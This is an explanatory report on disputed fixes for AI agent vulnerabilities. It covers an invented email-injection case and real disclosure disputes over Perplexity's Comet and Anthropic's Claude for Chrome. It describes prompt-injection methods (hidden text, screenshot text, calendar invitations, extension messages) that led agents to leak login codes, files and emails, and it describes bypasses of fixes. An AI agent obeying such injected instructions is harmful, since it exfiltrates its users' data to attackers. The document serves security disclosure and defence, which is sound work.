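# Who should decide whether an AI agent vulnerability has been fixed

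## What "fixed" means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Like other software, agents have security flaws. Outsiders, including academics, hobbyists, security firms and sometimes a competitor's staff, find many of them. The company that makes or runs the product (the vendor) then announces a fix. Sometimes the person or firm that reported the flaw (the finder) tests it again and says the fix does not work. This report calls such a fix disputed, and its arbiter is whoever has the authority to decide whether it works, or who decides in practice.

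An invented case shows how such a dispute arises. A company called Tarn sells an agent that reads a customer's email, manages the calendar and sends messages. Brandt is a researcher at a firm that sells filters for AI agents. In March, Brandt sends a test account an email with a hidden instruction, written in white text on a white background, to forward the newest passport scan to an outside address. Brandt then acts as the customer and asks the agent to summarise the unread mail. The agent reads the email and sends the scan to the outside address.

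Brandt reports the flaw to Tarn privately, and six weeks later Tarn announces a fix. Brandt sends the old email ten more times and nothing happens. Brandt then rewrites it as a dull note from an accounts department, in ordinary black text, and in three out of ten attempts the agent tries to forward the passport. Each time, the message is stopped by a new confirmation box, which asks the customer to approve any email to an unfamiliar address. Tarn says the flaw is fixed, but Brandt disagrees.

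### The attack, and the path of a report

Brandt used indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. Brandt needed no password or access to Tarn's servers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an everyday example. A recruiter's tool uses a language model to score CVs, and one applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The tool joins the recruiter's instructions and the CV into a single text, and the model predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing in that process marks which text is instructions and which is material to assess.

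An agent can do whatever its tools allow, so it can do more damage than a tool that only scores CVs. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company found by testing its own browser agent. A user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

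Brandt's private message to Tarn began coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed date. Tarn's staff then triage the report by reproducing the attack and judging how serious it is. Meanwhile, Brandt observes an embargo, keeping the details private so that criminals do not learn of the flaw before customers are protected. Tarn ships its fix. Ideally, somebody then does a retest, trying the attack again after the announcement, before one or both sides publish.

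Many vendors run a bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay for reported flaws under the vendor's rules, and many of these programmes use a platform such as HackerOne, where each report has a status. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, "triaged" means that the flaw is confirmed and still present. "Resolved" means that the attack no longer reproduces and no further action is needed. "Duplicate" means that the vendor already knew of the issue, from an earlier report or otherwise, though a vendor may also use it when one fix resolves several reports with the same underlying cause. "Informative" means that the information is valid but calls for no action. Vendors often use it to signal that they accept the risk, so a closed report may describe an attack that still works.

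The public side of the system is the CVE record, a catalogue entry that gives each known vulnerability an identifier so that people in different companies can tell they are discussing the same flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor itself, is allowed to issue these records. A record can include a note that somebody disputes it.

### Three claims in one word

When Tarn says "fixed", it may mean that the demonstrated attack no longer works. This is the easiest claim to check, because it only requires resending a particular email, and HackerOne's "resolved" means little more. But the claim is weak, because a filter that deletes white text would make it true. That filter alone would have been a partial fix, a change that stops the demonstrated attack but leaves its cause in place. David C is wary of this kind of filter because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless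 ways.

A customer who hears "fixed" may well think that the whole class of attack no longer works, so that no email, however worded, can turn the agent against its user. Developers can sometimes fix ordinary software this thoroughly. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot read the data as a command whatever the attacker types. A reviewer can confirm the fix by reading the code. Tarn can show no comparable fix, and Brandt's three successes out of ten are enough to disprove any claim that the whole class has been fixed.

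A more modest claim, and probably a more useful one, is that the attack may still work but can no longer cause serious harm. Tarn's confirmation box is an example. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues for this approach by comparing an agent to a customer-service clerk who can grant refunds. The employer expects some callers to fool the clerk, so it caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a comparable check, called Safe Url, meant to detect when the assistant is about to pass something it learned in a conversation to a third party. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. David C also puts most weight on safeguards outside the language model, and passes on the rule that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's email would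 have no access to the passport folder.

Conventional code can enforce a limit of that kind, and engineers know how to inspect such code. But the limit has to cover every way the agent can send data out. If Tarn's agent can also write the passport number into a calendar invitation and send it to an outsider without asking, it can cause the same harm even though the confirmation box works as designed. The box also depends on the customer reading it before clicking, and the vendor and customer may disagree about which harms count as serious.

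So both sides in the invented dispute can be right. Tarn is right that the March email no longer works and that, as far as anyone has tested, the passport is safe. Brandt is right that strangers can still steer the agent. They would disagree even about whether the black-text email is a bypass, which is a changed attack that causes the same harm despite the fix. It is a bypass if the harm was an agent taking orders from a stranger, but not if the harm was the loss of the passport.

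Both also have an interest in which reading prevails. Tarn wants the report closed before customers start asking about it, and Brandt's employer sells filters and benefits when vendors' own defences look weak. Those interests are a good reason to have someone else retest the agent, but they don't affect whether it obeyed the email three times in ten. Much of the quarrel would go away if Tarn's announcement made clear which of these claims Tarn was making.

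### Why agents are harder to judge than ordinary software

Fixes for ordinary software can also be partial or bypassed, but people who find vulnerabilities in it can usually test the fix on a version that doesn't change. They install the numbered version that contains the fix, run the attack, and give the same file and steps to anyone who doubts the result. People who find vulnerabilities in AI agents lose most of these advantages.

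An AI agent's outputs vary between runs. OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. A single attempt with that request therefore had an even chance of failing before OpenAI had fixed anything. A vendor who tries an attack once and a finder who tries it twenty times can honestly report opposite findings, and how many attempts would settle the matter is a statistical question.

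The product also changes while its name stays the same. In December 2025 OpenAI moved all users of its Atlas browser to a newly trained model meant to resist attacks that OpenAI had discovered internally. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers an update to both sibling models, which kept their names. OpenAI had already issued a similar document for its August updates to GPT-5.6.

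OpenAI deserves credit for dating and publishing these changes, but two people who both write "tested on GPT-6 Sol" may still have tested different models. OpenAI also cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The filters around the model can change too, and outsiders can see even less of those changes. An attack may stop working for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability report, and a later update may make it work again.

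Much of an agent runs on the vendor's servers, so a finder sees only what goes in and what comes out. The automated attacker that OpenAI built to test Atlas tries an attack in a simulator, reads a full trace of the target's reasoning and actions, then revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI does not disclose those reasoning traces to outside users, and it considers this access an advantage over external attackers.

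That seems a fair reason to withhold them, but it means honest finders can't see them either. When Brandt's old email fails, Tarn can find out whether the model recognised the trick, a filter removed the text, or somebody blocked Brandt's address. From outside, Brandt can't tell which of these happened, and can't compare the agent with the March version because Tarn no longer runs it.

### Whether anyone has a general cure

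All this matters more because prompt injection has no known equivalent of the parameterised query, a change that a vendor could make once and a reviewer could recognise. David C, writing for the NCSC in December 2025, thought it very possible that the attacks may never be totally mitigated, and warned buyers about products that claim to stop them. Two weeks later OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web.

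Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and that even a 1% attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal) was a meaningful risk. On its help page for Claude in Chrome, an agent that works inside the browser, Anthropic names prompt injection as the biggest risk such tools face. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes widely used security guidance, still considered prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

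Results from newer models have partly challenged that consensus. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside testing firm. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the browser agent of Opus 5, another Claude model, across 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, however, attackers with fifteen attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

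OpenAI has a similar pair of results for GPT-6 Astra. In its own automated tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Progress has been real and quick, but it is not a cure as the parameterised query was. The evidence consists of success rates on particular tests, and an attacker with a new idea can try something those tests don't cover. Sending fifteen emails also takes almost no effort. OpenAI's two figures for Astra show how a vendor and a finder could honestly disagree. The vendor could quote the 99.79% and the finder the 8.5%, both accurate and from the same document, because the first is an average over single attempts and the second allows repeated attempts and covers a different set of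 attacks. For now, the most a vendor can truthfully say about the whole class of attacks is that they rarely succeed against its agent on a specified test.

### Whose word stands

No institution is responsible for deciding between Tarn and Brandt. Existing procedures leave the decision with the vendor, though most were not meant to settle disputes. Under *HackerOne Process*, an internal guide that the software company GitLab publishes for its security staff, GitLab's own engineers decide whether a report is out of scope, informative, a duplicate or a feature. They also recheck the work of HackerOne's reviewers. On HackerOne, an organisation can ask the finder to retest a fix. If the finder cannot confirm it, the report may go back to "triaged". This is a real check, but it depends on the vendor asking for a retest.

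Once the report is marked "resolved", HackerOne requires a finder with a bypass to file a new report that refers to the old one. The new report starts again at triage, and the old one keeps its "resolved" label. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, either side may ask to make a closed report public. In programmes with the standard setting, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects, but Tarn can object. The CVE catalogue does not guarantee an independent judgement either, because the CNA that would write the record may be Tarn.

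Brandt can therefore file the black-text email as a new report and wait, or publish it and risk breaking the programme's rules. Until someone publishes it, Tarn's customers have only Tarn's word that the flaw is fixed.

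## Perplexity's Comet browser: retests by a competitor and by security firms

Perplexity, known mainly for its AI search engine, has been in Tarn's position several times with one product, its browser Comet. Comet's assistant can read the page on screen, open other pages and act on sites where the user is already logged in. Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people on a waiting list, then made it free to everyone on 2 October. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, puts Comet in its highest band for autonomy because the assistant needs no further approval once the user has given it a task.

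Brave, which makes a rival browser, and Zenity and SquareX, which sell security products, each reported a flaw in Comet within four months of its release. All three published accounts that did not fully match Perplexity's statements.

### Brave: "appears to be patched"

In the summer of 2025 Brave was preparing to let its assistant, Leo, browse the web for users, and its staff examined other products for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request. Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, hid instructions in a Reddit comment. If a user opened that discussion and clicked the summary button, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's open Gmail account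 and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the vulnerability to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and put in a fix. Brave retested it a day later, found it incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. After final tests on 13 August, Brave wrote that the vulnerability "appears to be patched", and published those words in the timeline of its 20 August post. Brave later updated the post to say that further testing had shown Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported it again.

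PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that "this vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had "worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it". It is unclear whether Perplexity said this before or after Brave's update. If it was before, Perplexity was only repeating its competitor's conclusion in firmer words.

Even after the update, both statements could have been true. "This vulnerability" may mean the Reddit comment, while "the kind of attack" covers every page containing instructions for the assistant. Brave did not describe the attack that got through, so readers could not tell whether the original comment had started working again or Brave had found a way around the fix. It was reasonable to withhold details of an attack that still worked, but this made the claim most damaging to Perplexity the hardest for others to check.

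The original attack was also hard to check. Anyone with Comet could have repeated the demonstration, but in August getting Comet required an expensive subscription or an invitation. Brave carried out all the publicly recorded retests and changed its judgement twice.

On 27 July, Comet users were running a browser with a serious flaw and a fix that did not work, but they could not have known this until Brave published its post on 20 August. The post at first said the flaw was apparently fixed, and was later updated to say it was not. Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet that risked sensitive user data* added to the confusion. It dates Brave's report to 11 August, which was when Brave gave notice that it would publish. It also says Brave called the flaw unfixed on the day of publication, when the post at first said the opposite, and then reports Perplexity's assurance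 to CNET that the flaw was patched.

Brave reported a different attack in October. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it, so Brave hid instructions in a page as faint blue text on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice them, but Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the user's question. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib point out that this attack gets past defences that clean up a page's text. They could only guess how Comet read the image, because its code is not public.

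Brave reported the screenshot attack on 1 October and gave notice of publication on 2 October, the day Perplexity opened Comet to everyone. It published on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix, no retest and no reply from Perplexity, so a user could learn how the attack worked but not whether it still worked. On 22 October, according to PPC Land, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry". That was franker than saying "this vulnerability is fixed", and more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an email account open in Comet.

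### Zenity: the finder as verifier

Also on 22 October, Zenity reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet send files from the user's computer to an attacker. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains that the invitation looked normal at the top but had instructions far below, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant followed the instructions to an outside website, then searched the computer for a file, read it and sent the contents to the attacker. In one version Comet warned the user after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

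Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the report, raised it to the top severity level on 21 November, but Perplexity did not contact Zenity until 4 December, 43 days after the report. The two companies then worked closely, meeting on 17 December and setting up a direct channel. On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix and asked Zenity to confirm it.

Zenity replied on 27 January that the route it had reported was closed, but that the assistant could still reach the files if the attacker wrote the files' address in a different form. Perplexity started on a second patch the same day. Zenity extended the time it planned to keep the details private from 90 days, a period that Google's vulnerability researchers also use, to 120. Perplexity issued the second patch on 11 February. Zenity confirmed the fix on 13 February and published the details on 3 March.

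The 90 days, counted from the report, ran out on 20 January, three days before there was any fix. Zenity could have published then, or a week later, when it knew that the fix had failed. Publishing on either date would have given a working attack to anyone who could copy a calendar invitation. The extension ran to 19 February, and Zenity waited until 132 days after the report. This looks like the right decision, since Perplexity was plainly working on the problem, but for more than four months Comet users did not know they were at risk when they asked the assistant to accept a meeting.

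They did get one indirect warning. In November Zenity had reported a related attack, in which a similar invitation steered Comet into the user's vault at 1Password, a password manager. 1Password decided its product was not at fault, but on 30 January it published Hall and Sen (2026), *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. In it, the company warned about agents that act on untrusted content with the user's permissions, and announced a setting to turn off automatic sign-in to its web app. The advisory came out between Comet's failed fix and the second patch, a month before Zenity published anything.

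### Why a block on files is easier to confirm

Both patches for the file attack changed Comet's ordinary code, which now blocks the assistant from opening any address that leads to a file on the user's computer. Zenity calls this a hard boundary. The malicious invitation may still cause the language model to try to open the file, but the browser will block the attempt regardless of the attacker's wording. Users can still open their own files by hand.

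A rule like this always produces the same result for the same request. If an address is blocked once, the tester knows that this form of address is closed, and anyone with the same version of Comet can repeat the test. When the rule failed, Zenity could name the form of address that got through, and Perplexity's engineers could look at the rule and see why.

A change in how the model processes a page is much harder to confirm, because the result depends on wording, language, layout and chance. Zenity wrote some of its instructions in Hebrew because it found that this helped them get past Comet's safeguards. Perplexity also hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to attack Comet before its release. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a fake system warning that the consultants wrote in April 2025 with three accidental spelling mistakes.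 The attack worked, but when they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A few clean retests can therefore mislead, since anyone who used only the corrected version would have seen the attack fail on a browser that was still vulnerable.

Zenity's two timelines describe Perplexity's responses to the file and password vault attacks differently. For the files, Zenity recorded a "successful remediation". For the vault, it recorded only that Perplexity had introduced new measures, and wrote that this pattern of attack "may be harder to achieve now". Perplexity had improved its detection of injected instructions, made the assistant stricter about asking for confirmation, and added a setting that lets users block it from chosen sites. The second post in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series dates these measures to 13 February, the same day that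 Zenity confirmed the file patch. Zenity's caution about the vault seems justified, because only the site block is a hard boundary, and users have to set it up themselves.

But even a definite test can be too narrow. On a later, undated page, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity says it got past the file block twice. One bypass used the form of address it had reported in January. The other added an ending to the address. This second bypass does not appear in the March timeline, so Zenity presumably found it after declaring the fix successful. Zenity says it reported additional bypasses to Perplexity, but gives no dates and does not say whether the second one has been fixed. Zenity is the only source for this part of the story.

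Perplexity's rule seems to have checked how an address was written rather than what it opened. That mistake is common in ordinary software, and engineers know how to correct it, for instance by having the browser work out the final destination before applying the rule. Nobody has an equivalent method for every possible wording of a calendar invitation. The hard boundary is therefore still easier to judge, even counting Zenity's experience against it.

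The block also covers only one kind of harm. It does not protect the password vault, which the assistant reaches through an ordinary website. Zenity also reports that it steered Comet into programs running on the user's own machine and used them to take control of the whole computer. A user who heard in March that Perplexity had fixed "the Comet vulnerability" would not have known which vulnerability that meant.

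Zenity has described the fixes inconsistently. In its press release of 3 March, Zenity (2026) said that Perplexity had addressed the "underlying browser-side agent execution issue". In the technical post published with it, Zenity claimed only that the demonstrated attack no longer worked. Its later page says that each fix "missed the behavior underneath". This is more accurate than the press release, since neither patch was meant to stop the assistant from following a stranger's instructions.

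Zenity sells companies protection against agent hijacking, and the later page ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. It benefits when readers conclude that vendors cannot secure their own agents. But it would look careless if it certified a fix that then failed, so it also had a reason to test properly. Perplexity let Zenity make the final judgment by asking it to confirm the fix, and had a reason to listen because Zenity controlled the publication date. This arrangement caught a failed fix while the details were still private, whereas the last retest in the dispute with Brave came after publication.

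### SquareX: a denial and an update

SquareX sells a browser extension that protects companies against web attacks. On 4 November 2025, while Zenity's report was still unanswered, SquareX told Perplexity about a different problem. It published its findings 15 days later, on 19 November.

According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, Comet came with two built-in extensions that users could neither see in the usual list nor switch off. One of them could use a programming interface, the MCP API, to run commands on the user's computer, which ordinary browsers deliberately prevent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI applications to tools and data. Only pages on Perplexity's own web domain could communicate with the extensions, so an attacker first had to get access, for example by exploiting a flaw in one of those pages,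 intercepting traffic, or replacing one of the extensions with an impostor. SquareX demonstrated the attack by using an impostor extension to run ransomware, which did not require prompt injection. Its complaint was about how much power Comet's ordinary code had.

Perplexity strongly rejected the report. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* quotes Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer calling the report "entirely false", and SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* includes the phrase "fake security research". Perplexity raised three objections, some more convincing than others.

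Perplexity correctly said that the video showed a person, not the Comet assistant, turning on developer mode and installing malware by hand. SquareX agreed, but said it had chosen this method to show the danger without breaking into Perplexity's systems. It added that a real attacker would more likely exploit a flaw in one of Perplexity's web pages.

Perplexity also said that users had to consent, by setting up any local tool themselves and approving the commands that followed. SquareX contradicted this account of the demonstration, saying that it had installed no such tool and had seen no request for permission. It also said that the attack had worked on every copy of Comet for Mac and Windows.

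Dwyer also objected that SquareX had never properly reported anything. According to Dwyer, SquareX sent a link to a Google document that Perplexity could not open, then ignored a request for access. SquareX said it had made a submission and heard nothing back. Neither side's correspondence is public. A bounty platform would at least have kept a dated copy of the report.

Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that after SquareX published, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. SquareX's demonstration then produced a message that the feature was not enabled. Perplexity confirmed the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". It reasoned that the publicity would lead other people to try their own attacks, and that if even one succeeded, "we've still failed our users".

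Perplexity denied the flaw while changing the product, which is not necessarily inconsistent, because a company may sensibly switch off a feature it believes is safe. But Perplexity was wrong to call the claim "entirely false". It described the interface itself as "simply how Comet can run MCPs locally", so the interface existed and could run commands. The remaining dispute was about consent and how likely an attack was. SquareX also overstated its case. It wrote that ransomware ran "without any user consent", but its demonstration depended on someone installing a malicious extension.

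In SecurityBuzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which also sells browser security, said that the demonstrated attack "requires clearing a significant bar". But Hacktron, another security team, found a scripting flaw on a Perplexity subdomain that let it send messages to Comet's built-in extension, the sort of foothold SquareX had described. This weakens Perplexity's argument that the whole scenario was "contrived", though it does not show that an attacker could have gone on to run commands.

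The dispute about consent would at first have been unusually easy to settle. An independent tester could have installed Comet, followed SquareX's steps and watched for a permission box. SquareX says that three outside researchers replicated the attack, though the press reports do not name them. Perplexity's update protected users by disabling the interface, but it also made the dispute much harder to resolve, because nobody could repeat the test on the current version.

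On 20 November, Help Net Security published Perplexity's statement that it was "categorically false" to say Comet did not obtain consent for local system access. By then, Perplexity's bounty programme had had Zenity's report for four weeks, and that report showed the assistant reading local files without consent. Bugcrowd raised the report's severity rating the day after the statement was published. Zenity's route to local access was different from the one Perplexity was responding to, and the spokesperson may well not have known about it. But readers in November had only the denial, which was wrong on the broader question of whether Comet obtained consent before accessing local files.

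Users knew nothing about the interface before 19 November, and afterwards they had two contradictory accounts. According to SquareX, the update was not documented publicly, so users had to learn from the press that the feature was off. Nobody ruled on the dispute. Perplexity decided what happened to the product, and said it acted because of the publicity.

Two other reports about Comet followed a similar course. LayerX, also a browser-security firm, reported in August 2025 that a malicious link could make the assistant send out email and calendar data. Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. In October, a Perplexity spokesperson said that LayerX's report had been badly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had later found the issue independently and patched it (Perrigo, 2025, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the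 Web Riskier*). The second report, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), covers hidden instructions in content that Comet reads. According to an update at the top of it, Perplexity reassessed the flaw after the first disclosure and gave it a higher classification. In both cases Perplexity's first assessment was too low and would have misled a customer who relied on it, though Perplexity may receive many poor reports and these may have been among them.

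### What a competitor's interest changes

Brave was about to launch a competitor to Comet, and its August post opens by describing that product and promising "robust security guardrails". The research also brought Brave attention and influence. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the work "shaped the conversation in 2025" and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations for its Atlas browser. A reader could reasonably trust Brave's findings less than those of someone with nothing to sell.

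Brave's interest as a competitor probably affected what it tested and published. It examined its competitors' products, and neither post reports a comparable attack on its own assistant, Leo. Brave also chose how long each vendor had before publication. Perplexity had 26 days in the summer and 20 in the autumn, while Fellou, a smaller browser covered in the same October post, had 62. Brave withheld a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, at the vendor's request. It may have had good reasons for these differences, but it does not give them.

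Brave's posts therefore don't show that Comet was worse than other browsers. Researchers at the University of Washington, who don't sell a browser, studied seven of these products and found that four gave attackers a way around the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. They carried out an attack on ChatGPT Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in Comet, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Gemini.

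Brave's interest as a competitor did not change whether the Reddit attack worked. Perplexity accepted the report within two days and later thanked Brave for its help. Trail of Bits had the opposite interest, since it was working for Perplexity, and in April 2025 it had already shown that a user who asked Comet to summarise a hostile page could have the contents of their Gmail account stolen. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says that the audit helped the company to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Comet launched on 9 July. Sixteen days later Brave reported an attack that began with the same kind of request and also read the user's Gmail, so Perplexity had not closed the whole class of attacks.

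Perplexity's own consultant, Trail of Bits, and its competitor, Brave, agreed about the weakness, but Brave published after 26 days and Trail of Bits after about ten months, on 20 February 2026. That month, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reported that it had found no documented outside testing of Comet. Trail of Bits had tested it, but users had no way of knowing. Anyone who wants findings only from testers without a competing product may therefore have to wait for them, because testers hired by a vendor usually publish only when the vendor agrees.

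Brave's one clear mistake also favoured Perplexity. On 20 August it wrongly announced that the attack appeared to be patched. If rivalry had distorted the test, the error would probably have gone against Perplexity. A competitor's statement that a fix works should arguably count for more than the same statement from the vendor, because the competitor would have gained by finding that the fix failed.

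The more likely cause of the mistake is that the final test was too limited. Chaikin and Sahib do not say how many attempts or variations they made on 13 August. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Perplexity staff, including Polley, and university researchers, gives evidence of how much this matters. They collected injected instructions from real websites and tried them on browsing agents in a closed test environment. Some of these attacks succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks when replayed as found. When a program analysed each failure and rewrote the instructions, the success rate rose to as much as 95%, and averaged 79% across the agents. The agents were not Comet itself, so the figures do not directly measure Perplexity's fixes, but they suggest that a retest which only repeats the old attack can miss most of the danger. A rival is useful as a tester because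 it has a strong motive to keep rewriting the attack.

A finder's interest matters most when outsiders have to take the finder's word. Brave published its demonstration with a video and a description that other people could try, so its motives hardly mattered. It later published an update without describing the attack or giving the number of attempts, so a sceptic could fairly ask for someone else to repeat the test. The same applies to Zenity's undated claim of a further bypass and to Perplexity's statement "This vulnerability is fixed". Perplexity provided no more evidence than Brave did in its update, and it had at least as much to gain.

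## Claude for Chrome: reports closed while researchers said the flaw remained

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. Unlike Comet, it is an extension, a small program that the user adds to an existing browser. It works from a side panel and can use whatever accounts the user has open. In the spring of 2026, two security firms reported that other extensions could send it commands. Anthropic called one report a duplicate and closed two more, while the firms said the flaw was still there. An extension's code sits on the user's computer, so outsiders could read the code in question, which they could not do in most of the disputes over Comet.

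### An earlier fix that both sides accepted

In December 2025, a researcher at Koi, a firm that helps companies monitor browser extensions, found that any website could send prompts to Claude through the Chrome extension. The extension had a type of message, built for onboarding new users, that passed text to Claude as if the user had typed it. It accepted this message from any page whose address ended in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted an outdated component from another company, Arkose Labs, with a flaw that let attackers run code there.

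Koi reported this through HackerOne on 26 December, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January Anthropic released a version that accepted the message only from claude.ai itself. Koi retested it three days later and found that the attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still exposed through the Arkose flaw. The report closed permanently on 24 February, after Arkose had fixed its part and a full retest had found no remaining problems. Anthropic handled this well, so what followed is hard to explain as general indifference to reports.

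But the January change was arguably a partial fix. It shortened the list of trusted addresses but kept the message type and the assumption that anything sent from a trusted address came from the user. Koi had no reason to object, since its own attack no longer worked. Three months later, LayerX sent the same type of message from claude.ai.

### ClaudeBleed and version 1.0.70

LayerX, which had also reported a flaw in Comet, told Anthropic on 27 April about an attack it called ClaudeBleed. The affected version, 1.0.69, was five days old.

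When a user opens claude.ai, the page contains Anthropic's code and any code that the user's other extensions have added. This is normal behavior for extensions such as ad blockers. The Claude extension checked the address of the page that a message came from, but this check could not distinguish messages sent by Anthropic's code from those sent by another extension's code.

An office that obeys every call from the front desk's phone has the same problem, because the number displayed is genuine but anyone who walks up to the desk can make the call. In January Anthropic had stopped accepting commands from other sources, but it still wasn't checking who was sending them through the trusted one.

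LayerX wrote an extension with no special permissions and used it to send Claude commands. Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied source code from a private GitHub repository. In another demonstration, it summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but the extension could supply that too.

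In this case, the attacker's order reaches Claude through the channel meant for the user, so the attacker doesn't need to hide it in an email. Even a model that recognised every hidden instruction would have little sign that this order came from an attacker. The flaw should therefore be fixed mainly in ordinary code, as with Comet's block on files.

Anthropic replied on 28 April. According to LayerX, the company called the report "a duplicate of a prior report tracking the same issue" and said that "a fix that removes the affected message handler has been merged" and would ship in "an upcoming extension release". A handler is the code that receives a message and acts on it, and "merged" means that developers had added the change to the company's working copy of the program. Removing the handler would have closed that route for messages, and it would have been simple to verify by checking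 whether the handler was still in the code.

According to LayerX, Anthropic left the handler in version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, and added approval steps instead. Actions such as opening or summarising a page now produced a request in Claude's side panel, where other extensions cannot click. This protected users in the default mode, "Ask before acting", who had to approve each request, but the original attack still worked in the other mode, "Act without asking". LayerX also says that a hostile extension could open a separate panel that behaved as if the user had chosen "Act without asking". If that is right, the approval step did not protect users in either mode from an attacker who knew how to do this.

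The fix was partial because it asked the user for approval but did not restrict who could send commands. LayerX wanted Anthropic to authenticate the sender, for example with signed requests, and to tie each approval to one action. Signing is hard to do securely because a script running inside the page may be able to read any secret the page holds. LayerX also suggested accepting messages only from named extensions and no longer trusting the website's address at all.

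LayerX's account needs some caution too. LayerX says in its summary that Anthropic promised a fix in "the next version", but in the reply it quotes, Anthropic mentioned only "an upcoming" release, so 1.0.70 may not have been the version Anthropic meant. By the time another firm tested 1.0.72, later in May, Anthropic had stopped outside code from passing Claude free text. LayerX also sells companies protection for AI browsers and a tool that blocks risky extensions, so it had a commercial interest in publicizing ClaudeBleed.

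The trade press did not test version 1.0.70 itself. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* and CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* both rely on LayerX for their descriptions of the partial fix. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, so readers had only LayerX's account, though the lack of a response does not show that Anthropic agreed with it.

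### Two more reports, both closed

CyberScoop had asked Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, for his opinion of ClaudeBleed. Manifold then examined version 1.0.72 and sent Anthropic two reports on 21 May. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, has the fullest account of what happened to the reports.

By then Anthropic had replaced free text with a fixed list, so outside code could only ask Claude to start one of nine tasks written into the extension. Three were practice exercises for new users, and three involved DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three had Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google Doc and its comments. LayerX's account of version 1.0.70 does not mention the list, so Anthropic probably added it in one of the next two versions.

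The list was a substantial improvement. A hostile extension using this route could now only start one of Anthropic's own tasks at a moment the user hadn't chosen, and could no longer tell Claude to send source code to a stranger. But not all of those tasks were harmless. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, one had Claude go through the inbox for promotional emails and click their unsubscribe links.
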